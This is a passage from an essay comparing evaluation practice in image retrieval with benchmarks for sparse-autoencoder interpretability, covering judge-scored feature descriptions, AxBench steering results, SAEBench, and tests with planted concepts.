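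Santini suggested two remedies. One is to record disagreement as a probability. If seven out of ten people put a picture under "sunset", it belongs to that category with a probability of 0.7. The other is to give people the same query as the system, compare the system's answer with each person's separately, and only then combine the results. This preserves each person's interpretation but takes much more work, because people have to answer every query in the test.

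A benchmark from Princeton went some way in this direction by recording how similar 121 people thought pictures were to the query, instead of a simple yes or no. It used 10,000 Corel pictures but has only eight queries, because collecting these judgments takes a lot of work.

### What shared tests fixed, and what they didn't

Müller, Geissbuhler and colleagues (2004), in *Benchmarking Image Retrieval Applications*, considered the lack of a common test one reason why image retrieval researchers could not demonstrate any improvement. Text search researchers had been sharing test collections since the 1960s, but image retrieval groups used small copyrighted collections that others could not obtain, and the Corel CDs were no longer on sale. TREC's organisers turned down a request to include image retrieval because no collection they could distribute seemed large enough.

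Evaluation was better in video retrieval. TRECVID began in 2001 as part of TREC and grew from 12 participating groups that year to 24 in 2003, when the data included more than 130 hours of video. The organisers scored every group in the same way, so groups couldn't choose easy themes or a flattering measure. But good results on the shared material didn't always hold elsewhere, as with the detectors trained on television news.

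Shared tests also encourage people to work on what can be scored. The Oxford buildings collection was a convenient standard because there is a definite answer to whether a photograph shows a particular building. Methods then became steadily better at finding buildings and slightly worse at finding scenes of the same kind. Another shared task, ImageCLEF, had the opposite problem in 2003, when its requests concerned the meaning of historical photographs and no participant used image features. For 2004, the organisers added a task with medical images that suited visual methods better. A radiologist chose its queries to cover the range of the collection, not from a record of what doctors had asked for. Müller, Geissbuhler and colleagues argued that tests should start from the needs of real users, but a test they helped to organise did so only in part.

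### How a vague description can score well

A dictionary for a language model may have tens of thousands of entries, too many for people to check by hand. Researchers therefore often have language models both write the descriptions and score them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show a language model some texts that activate an entry, and ask for a short description.
2. Give the description to a second model, the judge, with new texts that do or don't activate the entry.
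3. Have the judge predict from the description which texts activate it.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In detection, the judge decides whether a whole text activates the entry. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate it. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly each word activates it.

A wrong description will usually fail this test because it leads to wrong predictions, but a description that is too broad can pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry responds only to citations of court cases but is described as "legal text". In a collection of 100,000 texts, 1,000 are legal, and 100 of those contain such citations. The judge sees ten texts that activate the entry and ten random ones that don't. It gets the first ten right, and the random ten will probably include no legal text, so its expected accuracy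 is above 99%. But only one in ten of the collection's legal texts activates the entry, so the description's precision is 10%. If the ten random texts were contracts instead, the judge would get all ten wrong.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that detection and fuzzing penalise descriptions that are too narrow but give high scores to slightly broad ones. Another measure, clarity, has the opposite bias. It tests whether texts that a model writes to fit the description activate the entry. If the entry responds to citations, the description "legal text" would score badly, because most texts written to fit it would contain none. Using both kinds of measure gives some protection against both errors.

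A description can also be accurate without identifying the entry. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found more than 100 entries with the description "plural nouns". If two entries have the same description and activate on the same test texts, they must get the same detection score. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that "plural nouns" predicts when an entry activates, but not what distinguishes it from the others. *DECODE* (2026) brings people back into the process by having users compare pairs of entries, then check whether a description fits all the examples that activate the entry and none that don't.

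The choice of examples is another weakness. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o uses only the texts that activate an entry most strongly to describe the entry and rate how interpretable it is. The paper checks these ratings against those of human annotators, but if the annotators see the same examples, they may agree with the model because they make the same mistake. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead samples texts from every level of activation, including none, and has a model use the description to predict the level for 50 new texts. This can reveal that a description fits only the strongest examples, but random inactive texts will still include few near misses.

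The most serious criticism is that a judge may not need to read the description to score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested rules that ignored the description and used only how the test was built. On every stored fuzzing set it measured, such a rule beat the language model judges. Another rule, which used only the order of the text, beat a published GPT-4 simulator, although the researchers found that rule after looking at the data.

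This resembles searching for pictures of horses by matching a patch of grass. A high score can't show that a description is good if a rule that ignores the description scores higher. The paper recommends cutting texts at random positions, marking words in the false examples in the same pattern as in the true ones, and reporting the best such rule beside every score. It did not show that the flaw changes the ranking of entries, so comparisons between them may still hold even if the scores are too high.

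### AxBench and the simple alternatives

An entry with a good description may still not be useful for anything. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept.

The evaluation used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and two layers in each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions of entries in existing dictionaries for those models, which might seem to favour the autoencoders. For each concept, GPT-4o mini helped produce 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included near misses based on words with several meanings, such as a text about a savings bank for a concept about river banks.

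One of the simplest methods uses the difference between average activations, as some truth probes do:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

The method detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation lies along the direction $w$, and it steers the model by replacing each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

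$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is low if any of the three is low. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question gets 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

Methods such as the difference between averages were best at detection. For steering, telling the model in its prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. A new method by Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples, was competitive on both.

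Part of the problem was the names given to the entries. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched entries to topics using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each entry was active in posts with and without a tag, kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to affect the model's output, and chose a steering strength for each entry separately. With these changes, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

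This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some entries can do. But the comparison is uneven, because choosing the most promising entries is easier than steering with any concept on a given list. The method also needed labelled examples, so the autoencoder lost its main advantage over a probe. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well an entry represents a concept, but someone who only wants the model to write about baseball can still prompt it.

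*SAEBench* (2025) uses eight evaluations instead of two. Four measure how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations, how well the descriptions of its entries score, how useful the entries are as probes, and how often one entry absorbs another. The other four test whether changing entries can remove unwanted knowledge or a misleading correlation, affect one concept without affecting others, or separate related facts about the same thing. These four are closer to a test of faithfulness because they involve an intervention. Using several measures also makes it harder to choose the one that favours a new design, as retrieval researchers could when they used their own test sets.

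### Planting concepts with known answers

Researchers can't measure an autoencoder's recall on a real network because nobody has a full list of the network's concepts. They can measure it on artificial activations, which they make from directions they have chosen, by checking which of those directions the autoencoder finds.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built activations by combining 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active in each example. The autoencoders had one entry for each direction and the right number of entries active at a time. Three of the four designs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered them nearly perfectly in one version of the data. Reconstructing activations well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found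 the directions that make them up.

The paper compares each planted direction with the nearest dictionary entry. A random dictionary is a useful baseline here too. With 3,200 entries in 100 dimensions, it would typically contain an entry with a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to any given direction, so an average similarity of 0.4 would be almost no evidence of learning.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar test for images, which pastes different objects into a picture and checks whether each kind of object has an entry that activates when it is present. Another image set provides near misses by changing one attribute in pictures of birds, though its makers designed it for concept bottleneck models.

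Success with planted concepts is weak evidence about real networks, because planted concepts may be easier to find than natural ones. The designer makes each planted concept a single direction that is independent of the others and either present or absent, while a natural concept such as "melancholic" may have none of these properties. The 1998 feedback experiments had the same defect, because they simulated a user whose targets could always be expressed in the system's features.

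Researchers learn more from a failure than from a success, if the task was no harder than the real one. Fitting 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions might be harder, but TopK succeeded in one version of the task, so that version was at least possible.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tried to make planted concepts more realistic by having them occur together, form hierarchies and overlap in activation space. They argue that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to show differences between improved designs, much as the TREC video was too hard to show differences between retrieval settings. Autoencoders trained on their artificial data reproduced known problems, including poor performance as probes and good reconstruction without good entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found a new problem: Matching Pursuit, a more flexible design, improved its reconstruction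 by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the planted concepts.

Reproducing known problems makes the artificial data more credible, but it doesn't show that the data will predict unknown ones. The result for Matching Pursuit is a prediction that researchers can test on real networks. Until they do, a planted test is most useful for ruling methods out.

### Which checks have changed a conclusion?

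Most of the evidence for these checks comes from separate studies, some in image retrieval and some in interpretability.

| Check | A conclusion it changed |
|---|---|
| A simple baseline | Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for steering, but prompting worked better |
| Data from another source | Detectors for television news seemed reliable, but most did poorly on other programmes |
| Near-miss negatives | A truth probe seemed nearly perfect, but it ranked statements containing "not" the wrong way round |
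| A stated user and task | Retrieval methods seemed to be improving, but only for people looking for the same building |
| An intervention | BERT's activations contained phrase boundaries, but removing them did no harm |

The first two have the most support because several groups found the same kind of result with different methods. Units in an image network had received different names depending on the data used, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found the same problem in a language model. This is partly why Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to test by steering, which changes what the model writes and doesn't depend on which texts happened to activate the entry.

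Steering can't replace the other checks, because it shows that a direction has an effect but not that the direction's name is right. Near misses, which are inputs that resemble the named concept but aren't examples of it, help to test the name.

Santini's proposal to use probabilities for uncertain labels and the advice to report a baseline rule that ignores the description both address real faults, but they remain recommendations. No one has yet shown that either reverses a ranking of methods or entries.

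The user and the task determine what counts as a good result, and stating them takes little effort. Pavlidis gives an example from programs that read printed text. For several years, papers reported that such programs recognised 97% to 98% of characters, which means more than 50 errors per page. A practical system needed at least 99.9% and had to flag uncertain characters. In a forensic search, on the other hand, people may tolerate several false matches as long as the system misses no true one.

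The same reasoning applies to a probe for lies. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a researcher reading 200 honest answers will see about two false alarms. A company that checks a million honest answers a day will get 10,000.

Explanations meant for people should also be tested on a task. The evaluations with pathologists and the online study of concept explanations both gave participants a task, and the online study showed that example pictures worked almost as well as lists of concepts. Asking participants only whether they liked the explanations would not have revealed this.
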